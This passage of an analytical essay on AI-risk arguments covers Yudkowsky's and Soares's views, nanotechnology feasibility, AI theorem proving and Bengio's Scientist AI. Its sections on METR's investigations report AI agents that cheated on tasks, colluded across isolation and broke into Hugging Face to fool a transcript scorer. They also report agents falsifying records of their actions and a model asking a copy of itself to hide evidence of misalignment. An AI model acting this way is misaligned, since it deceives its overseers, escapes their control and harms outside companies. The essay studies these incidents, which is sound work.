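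Over-pursuit and missing limits both explain the cheating well, because the cheating served only to raise the score. METR believes the wording of a task and of the surrounding prompts can change how often models cheat, which fits a missing limit better than a hidden aim. A few incidents that OpenAI shared with METR are harder to explain. They included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment, which an agent might make to protect either its score or itself.

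METR found it reassuring that the misbehavior was open, because if OpenAI could catch cheating and concealment, it would probably also catch systematic power-seeking. METR would worry more if a later model behaved much better, because that model might only have learned to hide its misbehavior. This is sensible, but it means that a model's record, good or bad, can't establish what the model is trying to achieve. METR thinks that ruling out concealment requires deep access to a company's internal systems. Its own access came under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the post, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

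### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI has to exploit a given flaw in a program and bring back a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days at OpenAI, more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' private reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a shorter summary with the same title that most of the agents ran on an unreleased internal model and that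 GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for roughly 5 per cent of the activity.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first said that its agents wanted to steal solutions to the benchmark. But METR found that within hours the agents had a general method for working out the flag for any task. They had also read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded from it that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. METR used AI tools to label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour, and an agent could give several.

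| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| Another agent assigned the work | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These numbers are rough. METR did not have time to check the labels in detail, and much of its analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation.

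Most of this looks like over-pursuit. The agents were pursuing a passing score, as assigned, and many had a task that nobody could pass honestly. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope, and one continued on the grounds that "task impossible, peers doing it." Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it.

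Over-pursuit doesn't explain why the agents helped each other. Agents shared discoveries that were no use for their own tasks, and some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances in order to give the others information. One that still had a very large budget agreed to end its run early after others urged it to. Many of these volunteers thought they had little to lose because they believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, but that doesn't explain why they wanted to help. Nobody had assigned them the goal of helping the group. Their cooperation is the best evidence in the incident that the agents had aims of their own, though the group was still working towards the assigned scores. People on a team also behave this way, so a model that had learned from human text might do the same without any settled loyalty to copies of itself.

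The agents observed some limits and ignored others. One proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and another vetoed this as social engineering, even though the group was already carrying out a large break-in. A third held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using its stolen access. One declined to join at all. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so. We would expect this unevenness if training shapes particular limits, and it shows that such limits may offer little protection when training has left gaps between them.

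Soares predicted that such a system would treat its overseers as obstacles. The agents did treat the scorer and both companies' automatic security checks that way. At least 20 per cent of those in METR's transcripts showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7 per cent did so in small tests. But the reasons they gave always concerned the scorer. They took little interest in hiding their reasoning, which people could read, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to deceive humans. When Hugging Face shut them out, some of the few still running noted that their access had stopped working, and waited. This is only weak evidence against Soares's second claim, because for most of the week no human visibly stood between the agents and a passing score, so the situation hardly tested what they would do if a human were in the way.

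One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt to her more than halfway to an AI takeover. She thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company, and that they might use it to corrupt later models. She concedes that the July agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky, but argues that they easily could have if they had been focused on fooling human investigators. A commenter on her post suggested that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task. Both descriptions fit the record, and the commenter's is not very comforting, because the agents still broke into a company. But if their aims came from the task, developers can change those aims by changing the task.

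METR did not investigate how the behavior arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unsanctioned message boards during training in May. If training rewarded agents that cooperated in this way, their helpfulness towards peers has an ordinary explanation, and developers could train against it. In July, before its own investigation began, METR called on companies to find out what motives lie behind such incidents and how training produces them, The Decoder reports.

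### Scattered errors

If ability on long tasks comes with a steady aim, one might expect a model's mistakes on such tasks to point in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same question at least 30 times and dividing their error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},\qquad \text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

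Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats on every attempt, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has an error-incoherence of 0, and one whose error comes entirely from variance has an error-incoherence of 1.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all models from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, software repair, and questions about an AI's own attitudes to safety. In every case, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Because harder questions take longer, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts that ran longer than the median were more incoherent than shorter ones but succeeded about as often. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions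 and tended to be less coherent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

The experiments are good evidence that these models did not fail by pursuing some steady unintended aim. How far they bear on outcome-seeking depends on what the measure counts as an error. In the software tasks, each attempt gets a 1 for every automated test the repaired program passes and a 0 for every one it fails. Suppose that a model passes a particular test in a fraction *p* of its attempts. Its error on that test is 1 − *p*, made up of a squared bias of (1 − *p*)² and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), so its error-incoherence is

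$$\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p}=p$$

A model that never passes scores 0, the same as a model steadily pursuing the wrong goal, even though it may just not know how to fix the program. A model that passes every time by cheating counts as making no errors, so the measure would miss the behavior that METR found in Sol. Besides, Soares's claim is about how systems succeed at long tasks, and a model could steer firmly towards a result whenever it succeeds but still fail in a different way each time.

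The Hugging Face agents were incoherent in some respects, and their behavior was a long way from the good plan that Yudkowsky compares to a laser. Hundreds of them attacked another company to defeat a transcript check that OpenAI had never switched on, often with no clear idea of how the attack would help. Because the check was off, any of them could have scored full marks by handing in the flag they had already worked out.

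Scattered failures give little protection, however, when many agents work at once and share what they learn. If each of 700 agents had an independent 1 per cent chance of finding a way past some barrier, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 99.9 per cent, and one success is enough if the others can copy it. Something like this happened in July, when single agents made the main discoveries and hundreds of others adopted them within hours. Hägele and colleagues themselves found that combining several attempts made a model's errors more coherent. The industrial accidents they predict could therefore be large, and an AI workforce big enough to do years of safety research in months would have the same advantage in numbers as the agents in July.

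## Molecular nanotechnology as a test case

Repairing software and breaking into companies are a long way from the work that Yudkowsky thinks could end the acute risk period. His usual example is molecular nanotechnology, which means building machines by placing individual molecules precisely. AI has already done some of the steps towards it, so we can ask which kinds of thinking the remaining steps would need.

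### Drexler's proposal and Yudkowsky's two uses for it

Drexler introduced the idea to the public in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and set out the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992). Chemists usually mix reactive molecules and let them collide at random. Drexler proposed that a tiny machine could instead hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot, building a complicated object piece by piece. A machine that could build copies of itself would multiply very quickly. He expected engineers to start with proteins, which living cells already make to order, and work up to stiff, diamond-like materials. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group formed in the early 2000s to pursue this, described the end product as a factory, perhaps small enough for a desktop, that would turn simple gases such as propane into large products with every atom in its planned place.

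Yudkowsky uses nanotechnology first as something a hostile AI could build. In MIRI's edition of *AGI Ruin*, it is his example of how a sufficiently intelligent system could overpower people without depending on human infrastructure. He chose it because others had already analysed in detail the minimum that such machines should be able to do.

He also uses nanotechnology as an example of the least dangerous job that might be enough. He told Ngo in 2021 that if humanity survived at all, he hoped it would be by using a superintelligence only to engineer nanosystems. He considered that lethally dangerous, but less so than having it do alignment research. If human skill were enough, he said, he would be gathering the smartest people alive to do the job directly.

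The second use depends on nanotechnology much more than the first does. A hostile AI could use some other weapon if nanotechnology turned out not to work, but an AI meant to end the acute risk period by this route needs it to work within the roughly two years that Yudkowsky thinks would be available.

### Five kinds of thinking

Ngo asked what separates protein folding from designing nanotechnology that could, for example, assemble itself into a computer. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had recently become very good at predicting how proteins fold. Yudkowsky thought this might be a crux. If getting from proteins to nanomachines involved no different kind of challenge from folding, he said, "we could maybe just safely go do that using AlphaFold 3", a hypothetical successor that he assumed would be just as safe. He didn't believe that folding was the only kind of challenge involved. He added that anyone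 with a specific explanation of why nobody had built an AI nanoengineer could name the other kinds of thinking it needed.

Neither of them went on to list those kinds, but the job divides fairly naturally into five.

| Kind of thinking | Question it answers | Has an AI learned it from examples? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a structure | What shape will this molecule take? | Yes for most single proteins, less reliably for groups of molecules |
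| Designing a part | Which molecule would have this shape, or grip this target? | Often, for proteins, with laboratory tests to pick out the successes |
| Designing a system of parts | Which parts would work together as a machine? | Only for simple assemblies |
| Choosing experiments | What should we test next, and why did the last test fail? | Partly, mostly where people have already narrowed the options |
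| Acting in an open environment | What should the machine do about something nobody planned for? | Not for molecular machines |

Prediction is the best-measured case. CASP is a contest in which entrants predict protein shapes that experimenters have measured but not yet published. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of the experiments. The real AlphaFold 3 came out in 2024 and also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and small molecules. It is passively safe in the way Yudkowsky assumed, but it is far from able to do nanoengineering.

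Researchers have since learned to work in the other direction, starting with a shape and designing a protein that folds into it. In 2023, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington released RFdiffusion, which generates new proteins to a specification. BindCraft, a design program published by another group in 2025, produced proteins that bound their targets in 10 to 100 per cent of laboratory tests, depending on the target. That year, Baker's laboratory also reported enzymes designed from scratch for a reaction with several steps. None of these programs required any knowledge of people or any goal outside the design problem.

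This record favors the optimist more than Yudkowsky's general argument suggests. He told Ngo that in 2008 he was confident a superintelligence could solve protein folding, but could not have predicted that a system well below human general intelligence would do it by 2021. Systems below that level later managed the second kind of thinking too.

But both successes depended on an unusual supply of examples. AlphaFold 2 learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over about fifty years. Nobody has built a molecular factory, so there are no working examples to learn from. A designer would have to reason from physics, simulate, or run experiments to produce the missing data. This is at least part of the answer to Ngo's question, and it suggests that the methods behind AlphaFold will not simply extend to the harder items on the list.

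Designing a system is also harder than designing its parts one at a time. Biochemists have designed proteins that assemble into cages and into simple axles with rotors. But in a factory, each part has to supply, move or correct others, so changing one alters what the rest must do. Yudkowsky is referring to this kind of coherence when he compares a good plan to a laser.

He thought an AI that chose experiments would be more dangerous still, because it would have to search for set-ups whose results could distinguish between rival hypotheses. An AI that only analysed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run would be, he said, "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science". He knew of no pivotal act that required only this kind of analysis, and he thought nanotechnology would almost certainly require active science.

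Most of the recent progress in proposing hypotheses and planning experiments has come from general language models, which also write software and were trained on a great deal of text about human psychology. Specialist systems have done well at the top of the table, while generalists have made more progress towards the bottom. This partly supports Yudkowsky's claim about what developers will find first, although the generalists' lead in 2026 may be due to commercial demand for them.

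### Could a beaver do it?

Yudkowsky himself raised the optimist's best case, an AI that builds tiny machines the way a beaver builds dams, without a general ability to learn new subjects. It might be superb at building nanosystems but no better than people at understanding or manipulating people.

His answer was "Perhaps, but not by default". He saw several unsolved subproblems and did not know how to build such a thing. He also thought there would be easier ways to make an AI that could build nanotechnology, and that these would produce an AI able to kill its makers. As with the red and blue cars, developers would have to stop the skill from spreading.

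He said he would be proved wrong if the shallow patterns that AI systems learn combined into a nanoengineer that understands what it has to build but never learns generally enough to notice the wider world with humans in it. He called this one of the more plausible miracles anyone could name in advance, but he did not expect it to happen.

The protein designers are beavers in his sense, and they have become much better since 2021 without showing any sign of learning about the wider world. Nobody can yet tell whether this would continue through the next two kinds of thinking. The last kind may not be necessary, because an AI that designs a factory for a sealed laboratory does not have to operate anything outdoors, as it would if it ran machines that hunt down GPUs around the world. A beaver might therefore be able to produce nanotechnology but not end the acute risk period, because a desktop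 factory does not stop a rival laboratory. People would have to find a use for nanotechnology that would stop one, possibly without the AI's help.

### Whether the technology is possible

Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, thought Drexler's machines could not work. In 2001 he objected that their "fingers" would be too fat to fit around a single reaction and too sticky to release the atoms they held. The two debated the question in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes (the cell structures that assemble proteins) already position molecules for reactions.

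*grey goo is unlikely* quotes Smalley's reply that controlling a reaction takes a large, precisely shaped group of atoms around it, or "something very much like an enzyme". He added that enzymes mostly work in water, and that nobody can make steel or silicon chips that way. Drexler said that his factories would use mechanical positioning and no enzymes. The exchange ended without agreement, and neither man had an experiment that could settle it.

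In 2006 the US National Research Council reviewed the question in a report on the federal nanotechnology programme. It found that people could do the theoretical calculations but could not reliably predict which reactions such systems could carry out, how fast they would run or how many errors they would make. It recommended funding experiments that could be linked to the theory.

*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023), by a pseudonymous computational physicist, reports that the Nanofactory Collaboration hoped to complete three of its four stages by 2023 and to sell nanofactories by 2030. Nearly all its work was theoretical. In one simulation, a tool that was supposed to leave two carbon atoms on a diamond surface pulled them off again four times out of five. A later paper reported a more advanced simulation in which the tool worked every time, but titotal found that result hard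 to believe.

Only one experimental team joined, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. He told titotal that the team spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images of the surface, then switched to silicon and had more success. He also pointed out that researchers had first used a probe to arrange single atoms on a surface 33 years earlier, but nobody had yet used one to build even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure.

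Titotal guessed that, at the current rate of research, Drexler's kind of nanotechnology is at least sixty years away, if it ever arrives. Yudkowsky guessed in 1999 that it would come by 2010. That forecast was poor, but it was about human researchers, and his present argument is about something much smarter.

He has also argued that natural selection left better designs unexplored, because it works through small changes that each have to be useful, so it rarely arrives at things like freely rotating wheels, and because it builds with materials much weaker than diamond. In reply, titotal argued that the softness of proteins is an advantage, since enzymes work by bending, and that the stiffness of diamond is one reason attempts to build with it have failed. Both arguments can be right. Biology proves that self-copying molecular machines are possible, but it is much weaker evidence for the stronger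 and more versatile ones that Drexler described.

### What a million superintelligences could do

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, replied that the pace of human research is the wrong measure. He asked instead whether a million superintelligences could develop nanotechnology within a few years. He guessed about a 50 per cent chance of some very powerful nanofactory, but only about 5 per cent that it would use diamond-like materials, and said he had more or less made these numbers up. He and the physicist were both about 95 per cent confident that something self-copying and more impressive than existing life was physically possible. The physicist gave the diamond-like version odds of only 0 to 10 per cent, and did not know how impressive the best alternative could be.

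Kokotajlo and titotal disagreed mainly about how quickly an AI could run experiments. An AI learning Go can play huge numbers of games against itself, but laboratory experiments involve ordering parts, preparing samples and working out what went wrong last time. An AI that relies on human staff for this can only go as fast as they do, and titotal expected that building an automated laboratory to replace them would take more than a few years. Kokotajlo thought it might take less than a year with a whole nation of willing people to help.

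Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so extra laboratories do not speed them up. If there are *N* such rounds and each takes time *d*, the project takes at least *N* × *d*. Doing sixty years of work in two years means cutting *N* × *d* by a factor of thirty, for example by running a sixth as many rounds, each five times as fast. Doing it in three months, the bottom of Yudkowsky's range, requires a factor of 240. Greater intelligence mostly reduces *N*, because a better theorist needs fewer tests, while automation reduces *d*. A factor of thirty doesn't seem absurd for a field that has only ever had a handful of researchers, but an AI could not achieve it by thought alone.

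The delay would affect both hostile and helpful AIs. People would have many chances to notice a secret project that took years of laboratory work, and titotal thought they would probably catch it if they looked. A project to end the acute risk period could work openly but would miss its deadline. It would also need an AI that chose experiments and kept a programme on course for years, which is closer to the behavior that worries Soares than anything AlphaFold does.

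### If nanotechnology doesn't work

The pessimist's claim about danger requires some route to catastrophe, but Yudkowsky lists others besides nanotechnology. Commenting on *diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a copy of titotal's article on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that engineered organisms could do the same damage without any new materials.

Another reader thought that someone who changes the mechanism behind a prediction should become less confident in it. He imagined Alice, who says ten times that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an expert shows that the boilers are sound, she says the ship will sink anyway, on a sandbar. She may be right, but she should be slightly less sure. A third reader replied that the prediction had always been about a saboteur, and that the boilers were only an answer to people who kept asking how he would sink the ship. The second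 reader has the stronger argument, because a saboteur who has lost one of his best options is a little less likely to succeed, though the loss is small if he has many others. The physicist had never claimed to refute the case for AI risk as a whole.

On the claim about usefulness, Yudkowsky's position would become more pessimistic but no less consistent if nanotechnology were impossible or took decades. He would lose the safest of the sufficient tasks he has described in public, and he considers the main alternative, alignment research, more dangerous. If no AI could burn all GPUs in time, that example would also be little help in judging how capable an AI would have to be to do another sufficient task.

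### What would come first

Christiano argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that this scenario has events in the wrong order. He thinks that by the time any AI can defeat humanity with nanotechnology, other AI systems will either have killed people "in more boring ways" or have radically advanced human research. He doesn't expect AI to hide its abilities until then, because developers constantly train their systems to do impressive things, which selects against any system that holds back. He therefore expects AI to do something slightly less impressive than nanotechnology first.

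He also answers the objection that a million failed attempts at nanotechnology would be impractical. He expects the first great AI engineering projects to involve many people at the start and to combine many abilities that systems learned on smaller tasks with quick feedback. No system would then have to learn the whole job by trial and error.

One pessimist replied that research led mainly by people could be enough to produce an uncontrollable AI. He thought that by the time an AI could run the research itself, it would also be able to deceive its operators or escape, and would have reason to do that first, so the great advances in research would come after people had lost control. He assumes that the system already has aims of its own. Christiano's point about the order of inventions is compatible with that assumption but doesn't depend on it.

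Christiano is probably right that nanotechnology marks neither the threshold at which AI becomes dangerous nor the one at which it can do enough for safety research. By late 2026 AI was doing a large part of the AI laboratories' research, and hundreds of agents had broken into Hugging Face by ordinary hacking, while molecular factories existed only as designs. But this helps the optimist only if AI can do enough for safety research before it can kill people in boring ways. Otherwise the danger threshold is still the lower of the two, however far off nanotechnology is.

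## Whether predictors, theorem provers and question-answerers could do the work

Building a molecular factory would probably take an AI that chooses its own experiments and keeps at them for years. Many optimists would rather rely on a system that only proves theorems, predicts observations or answers questions, and leaves every action to people. Ngo and Yudkowsky spent much of their first conversation in 2021 on how much such a system could accomplish. They described a progression of tasks from proving theorems, through two kinds of science, to engineering.

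### From proofs to engineering

Theorem proving is the least worrying of these tasks because a computer can check the result and the task need not refer to the physical world. It still involves goals, but they concern steps in a proof. Yudkowsky pointed out that mathematicians prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones, and he thought that even a prover made of memorised patterns would need an outer search to give it direction, like the one in the game-playing program AlphaZero. He thought an AI with the general intelligence of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

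Science on data that the AI did not cause, such as a file of particle collider results, introduces hypotheses about the real world. Ngo saw this as a matter of degree, ranging from physics equations that are barely distinguishable from mathematics to people moving around in bodies. One reader of the conversation replied that a clever enough system could probably infer the rest from the collider file, since both are views of the same world. Yudkowsky suspected that even mathematics is not fully separate from the world, because people doing mathematics also infer what lies behind the things they observe. A very capable prover might start trying to work out where its theorems come from.

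If the AI also chooses the experiments, it has to plan. Statisticians measure the value of an experiment *e* by its expected information gain:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(e)=H(\theta)-\sum_{y}P(y\mid e)\,H(\theta\mid y,e)$$

Here θ is the unknown fact, *y* is a possible result, and *H* is the remaining uncertainty in bits. Suppose two explanations of why a drug fails are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. An experiment that comes out positive 90 per cent of the time under the first explanation and 80 per cent under the second reduces the uncertainty by about 0.014 bits on average. Another comes out positive 90 per cent of the time under the first and 10 per cent under the second. Either result makes one explanation 90 per cent likely, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so this experiment reduces it by 0.53 bits, about 37 times as much.

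To find the most informative experiment, a system must imagine each candidate, predict its possible results, score what it would know afterwards and pick the best. That is consequentialist cognition, even though the outcomes it scores are states of knowledge. Because the score counts only knowledge, releasing a new virus would be one of the best experiments for learning whether it spreads between people. Developers could add a penalty for harm, or let the system score only experiments that people have proposed. The second option is safer but gives up much of the benefit when nobody has thought of the good experiments.

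Engineering also has to produce a particular result. A scientist can learn as much from a failed experiment as from a successful one, but a vaccine has to work, so its designer must look for causes that produce that result and anticipate whatever might prevent it.

Ngo thought a system could have a little of this ability without having a lot, depending on its training data, much as GPT-3 had a shallow grasp of language. Yudkowsky suggested testing this by giving the system a problem slightly unlike its training data and seeing whether it fails. His own example shows that the result is hard to predict. He would have liked to say that the next GPT might multiply 27 by 18 but be unable to find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18 metres. He admitted that Codex, OpenAI's 2021 programming model, had already shown that those two abilities were very close together.

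### Theorem proving in 2026

Yudkowsky allowed in 2021 that a shallow system might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach. AI has since gone much further. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that computers cannot solve even approximately, and a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers. OpenAI had given its agents about 4,000 problems, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), and did not say which ones they failed to solve.

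At release, 127 of the 372 solved problems, about a third, came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) put the figure at about 42 per cent of the main results by late November, though the two figures may not count the same things. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts for errors within 24 hours (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026) and later corrected others whose flaws had invalidated their conclusions. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or fixable.

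The proofs without Lean code depend on human reviewers, who are slow. In late November, nobody had finished checking the proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. A 72news.ru summary of a Financial Times report (2026) quotes a number theorist who did not know whether anyone understood the proof, even though the result had simplified their work.

Lean can confirm that an argument proves the claim stated in the file, but people still have to check that this is the claim they care about. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge studied OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and found that the Lean proof and the written paper did not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does contain a solution. A later OpenAI result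 on Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, may have a more serious problem. Peter Woit's *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026) argues that OpenAI proved only a weak kind of existence that the rules of the million-dollar prize explicitly exclude.

The year's best-checked result was a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge developed with Claude, the company's AI model, and released on 20 November. The next day, the two organisations that maintain Lean and its main library certified both the proof and its statement of the problem, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is about 17 million lines long, and no human yet fully understands it.

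OpenAI said that nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to one agent. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, the company's strongest public service. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland, who advises people to treat the single-agent claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. OpenAI has published only abridged summaries of the model's reasoning, for ten groups of results. In *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that much of the effort went into checking. The Navier–Stokes work instead used a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars in computing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

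The Riemann proof took about six weeks under human direction. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) says that Alpöge directed the search towards certain approaches while Claude proposed and developed the arguments. Alpöge built on a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, and found a substitute for a technique that does not work with whole numbers. Claude then worked out how long a crucial chain of transformations had to be. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge concedes that his account of Claude's parts "might make zero sense".

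This supports Ngo's guess that AI could become far better than people at proving theorems without acquiring goals about the real world. If OpenAI's account is accurate, the model produced most of the results by searching over steps in an argument for a few hours, at someone's request, without needing to act on anything outside the argument. The results show that the work did not depend on such goals, but not that the model lacks them.

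But neither model was the narrow prover that Yudkowsky had in mind. The closest was AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024. It combined a language model with an AlphaZero-style search and learned by proving statements in Lean. General models soon overtook it, and they were trained on a great deal of text about people and computers. In MIRI's edition of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky contrasts training a system on terabytes of internet text with somehow preventing it from learning where its source code came from. A reader of the 2021 conversation had proposed something like the second approach, a prover given no data about the physical world. The reply was that developers would also have to hide the prover's code and hardware from it, and would end up with an expensive rock.

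The first systems to prove theorems well beyond human reach were general ones, which is consistent with Yudkowsky's claim about what developers find first. How dangerous such a model is depends on what else it can do when given tools. Three months before the October release, OpenAI's agents had used their tools to break into Hugging Face. The theorems are also not a counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim about weak pivotal acts, because none of the 372 results would stop a rival laboratory.

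### An AI that only explains

Bengio wants to keep the general knowledge and leave out the agency. With twelve colleagues he set out the design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (February 2025), which calls it a "Scientist AI". It has two parts. A *world model* proposes theories that could explain the available data and gives each a probability. An *inference machine* uses those theories to answer questions, also with probabilities. In symbols, where *D* is the data, *T* a theory, *q* a question and *a* an answer:

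$$P(a\mid q,D)=\sum_{T}P(a\mid q,T)\,P(T\mid D),\qquad P(T\mid D)\propto P(D\mid T)\,P(T)$$

The second expression is Bayes' rule. A theory gets a high probability if it was plausible to begin with, which here mostly means simple, and if it makes the data likely. The first expression averages the answers of all the theories, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a coding agent wants to delete some files. Under one theory, which has a probability of 90 per cent, the files are spare copies and the risk of serious harm is 1 per cent. Under another, which has a probability of 10 per cent, they are the only copies and the risk is 80 per cent. A system that relied only on the most probable theory would report a risk of 1 per cent. The average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 8.9 per cent, which might be enough to block the deletion. Bengio and his colleagues propose this kind of guardrail for other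 companies' agents as one of the first uses of a Scientist AI. They also want it to help with scientific research, including research on AI safety.

They call the design non-agentic because they think agency needs three things: intelligence, goals, and ways to affect the world, which they call affordances. The Scientist AI is supposed to have only intelligence. It outputs probabilities, and each question has just one correct probability given the data and starting assumptions. The system therefore has no freedom to choose between answers according to what people will do after reading them. While a language model learns to produce the kind of thing people write, the Scientist AI treats the fact that somebody wrote a sentence as an observation to explain, and one possible explanation is that the writer was lying.

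The design does involve a powerful search for good theories. But the system scores a theory by how well it fits existing data, and nothing that happens after it answers affects the score. So this search is not consequentialist cognition, whereas the search that Ngo's planner for imaginary situations would run is. On the ladder, the Scientist AI belongs with science on data that it did not cause. It could go one step higher by calculating the information gain of experiments that people suggest, since that needs only probabilities, but someone or something would still have to search through the possible experiments.

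The argument for safety applies to an exact sum over all theories, which nobody can calculate, so a neural network would have to approximate it. Bengio and his colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power, so that the system becomes safer as it becomes more capable. That would be a great advantage over agents, which get better at finding loopholes as their search gets stronger. That advantage depends on training that penalizes every kind of error, including errors on questions where nobody knows the truth. A network could also learn to plan internally because planning helps it choose which line of thought to follow. This is a modern form of Yudkowsky's objection that an oracle needs goals to decide how to think. Those goals would be less alarming because they would concern the answer and not the world, but the equations alone can't guarantee that they would stay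 limited to the answer.

In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, with about $30 million in donations to build such a system. In January 2026 he told *Fortune* that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because of the work there. By then he had not shown a trained Scientist AI that could do research anywhere near the level of the leading language models. Whether the design is a counterexample to the pessimist's claim depends on both how soon somebody can build it and whether it would be safe.

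### A textbook from the future

Some optimists have proposed having a language model predict something like Yudkowsky's imagined textbook from a hundred years in the future. A reader of the 2021 conversation suggested giving GPT-6, then a hypothetical successor to GPT-3, the title page of a book called *Advanced AI Alignment*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, dated March 2067, and letting it continue from "Chapter 1". The model would only predict the book's text, without writing code or carrying out plans. The reader thought this wasn't quite a pivotal act but might make one possible.

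Every document in a pure predictor's training data that claims to come from 2067 is fiction, a joke or an experiment. Given the title page of a technical book dated 2067, the predictor is therefore most likely to continue with what a writer today would imagine, including today's mistakes. If developers get the model to treat the book as real, the result may be worse. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) points out that by 2067 the author of a brilliant technical text may well be an AI, and perhaps a misaligned one. An accurate predictor would then write what that AI would write. The more the text has to exceed human ability, the more likely the model is to predict such an author.

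Predicting a human author doesn't remove the difficulty of the research. To predict a chess champion's moves reliably, a system has to be able to find moves about as good as the champion's. Similarly, to predict the contents of the book, it has to work out forty years of discoveries that nobody has made. Yudkowsky replied that all these proposals try to get fully general abilities by predicting text about agentic reasoning, and that this does not help. Another reader said that the difficulty was in showing that there are no unsafe prompts, rather than in finding a safe one, and that a model able to write chapters of the 2067 book might already be past the danger threshold.

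These objections show that an accurate predictor needs the ability to plan, but not that it would use this ability to pursue goals of its own. A detective can work out a murderer's next move without wanting to kill anyone. Predicting an agent becomes dangerous when people act on the predicted text without understanding it, or run it as commands, because they are then carrying out that agent's plans.

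In the safer version of the proposal, Hubinger and colleagues suggest requesting only work that human researchers could plausibly have produced, such as the papers a good team would write over the next year. This would save labor more than it would supply new insight. Developers could put the predicted papers into the next prompt and ask for the following year's, but errors would build up. If each predicted year has an 80 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that ten in a row are all sound is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, unless people test each year's results before going on.

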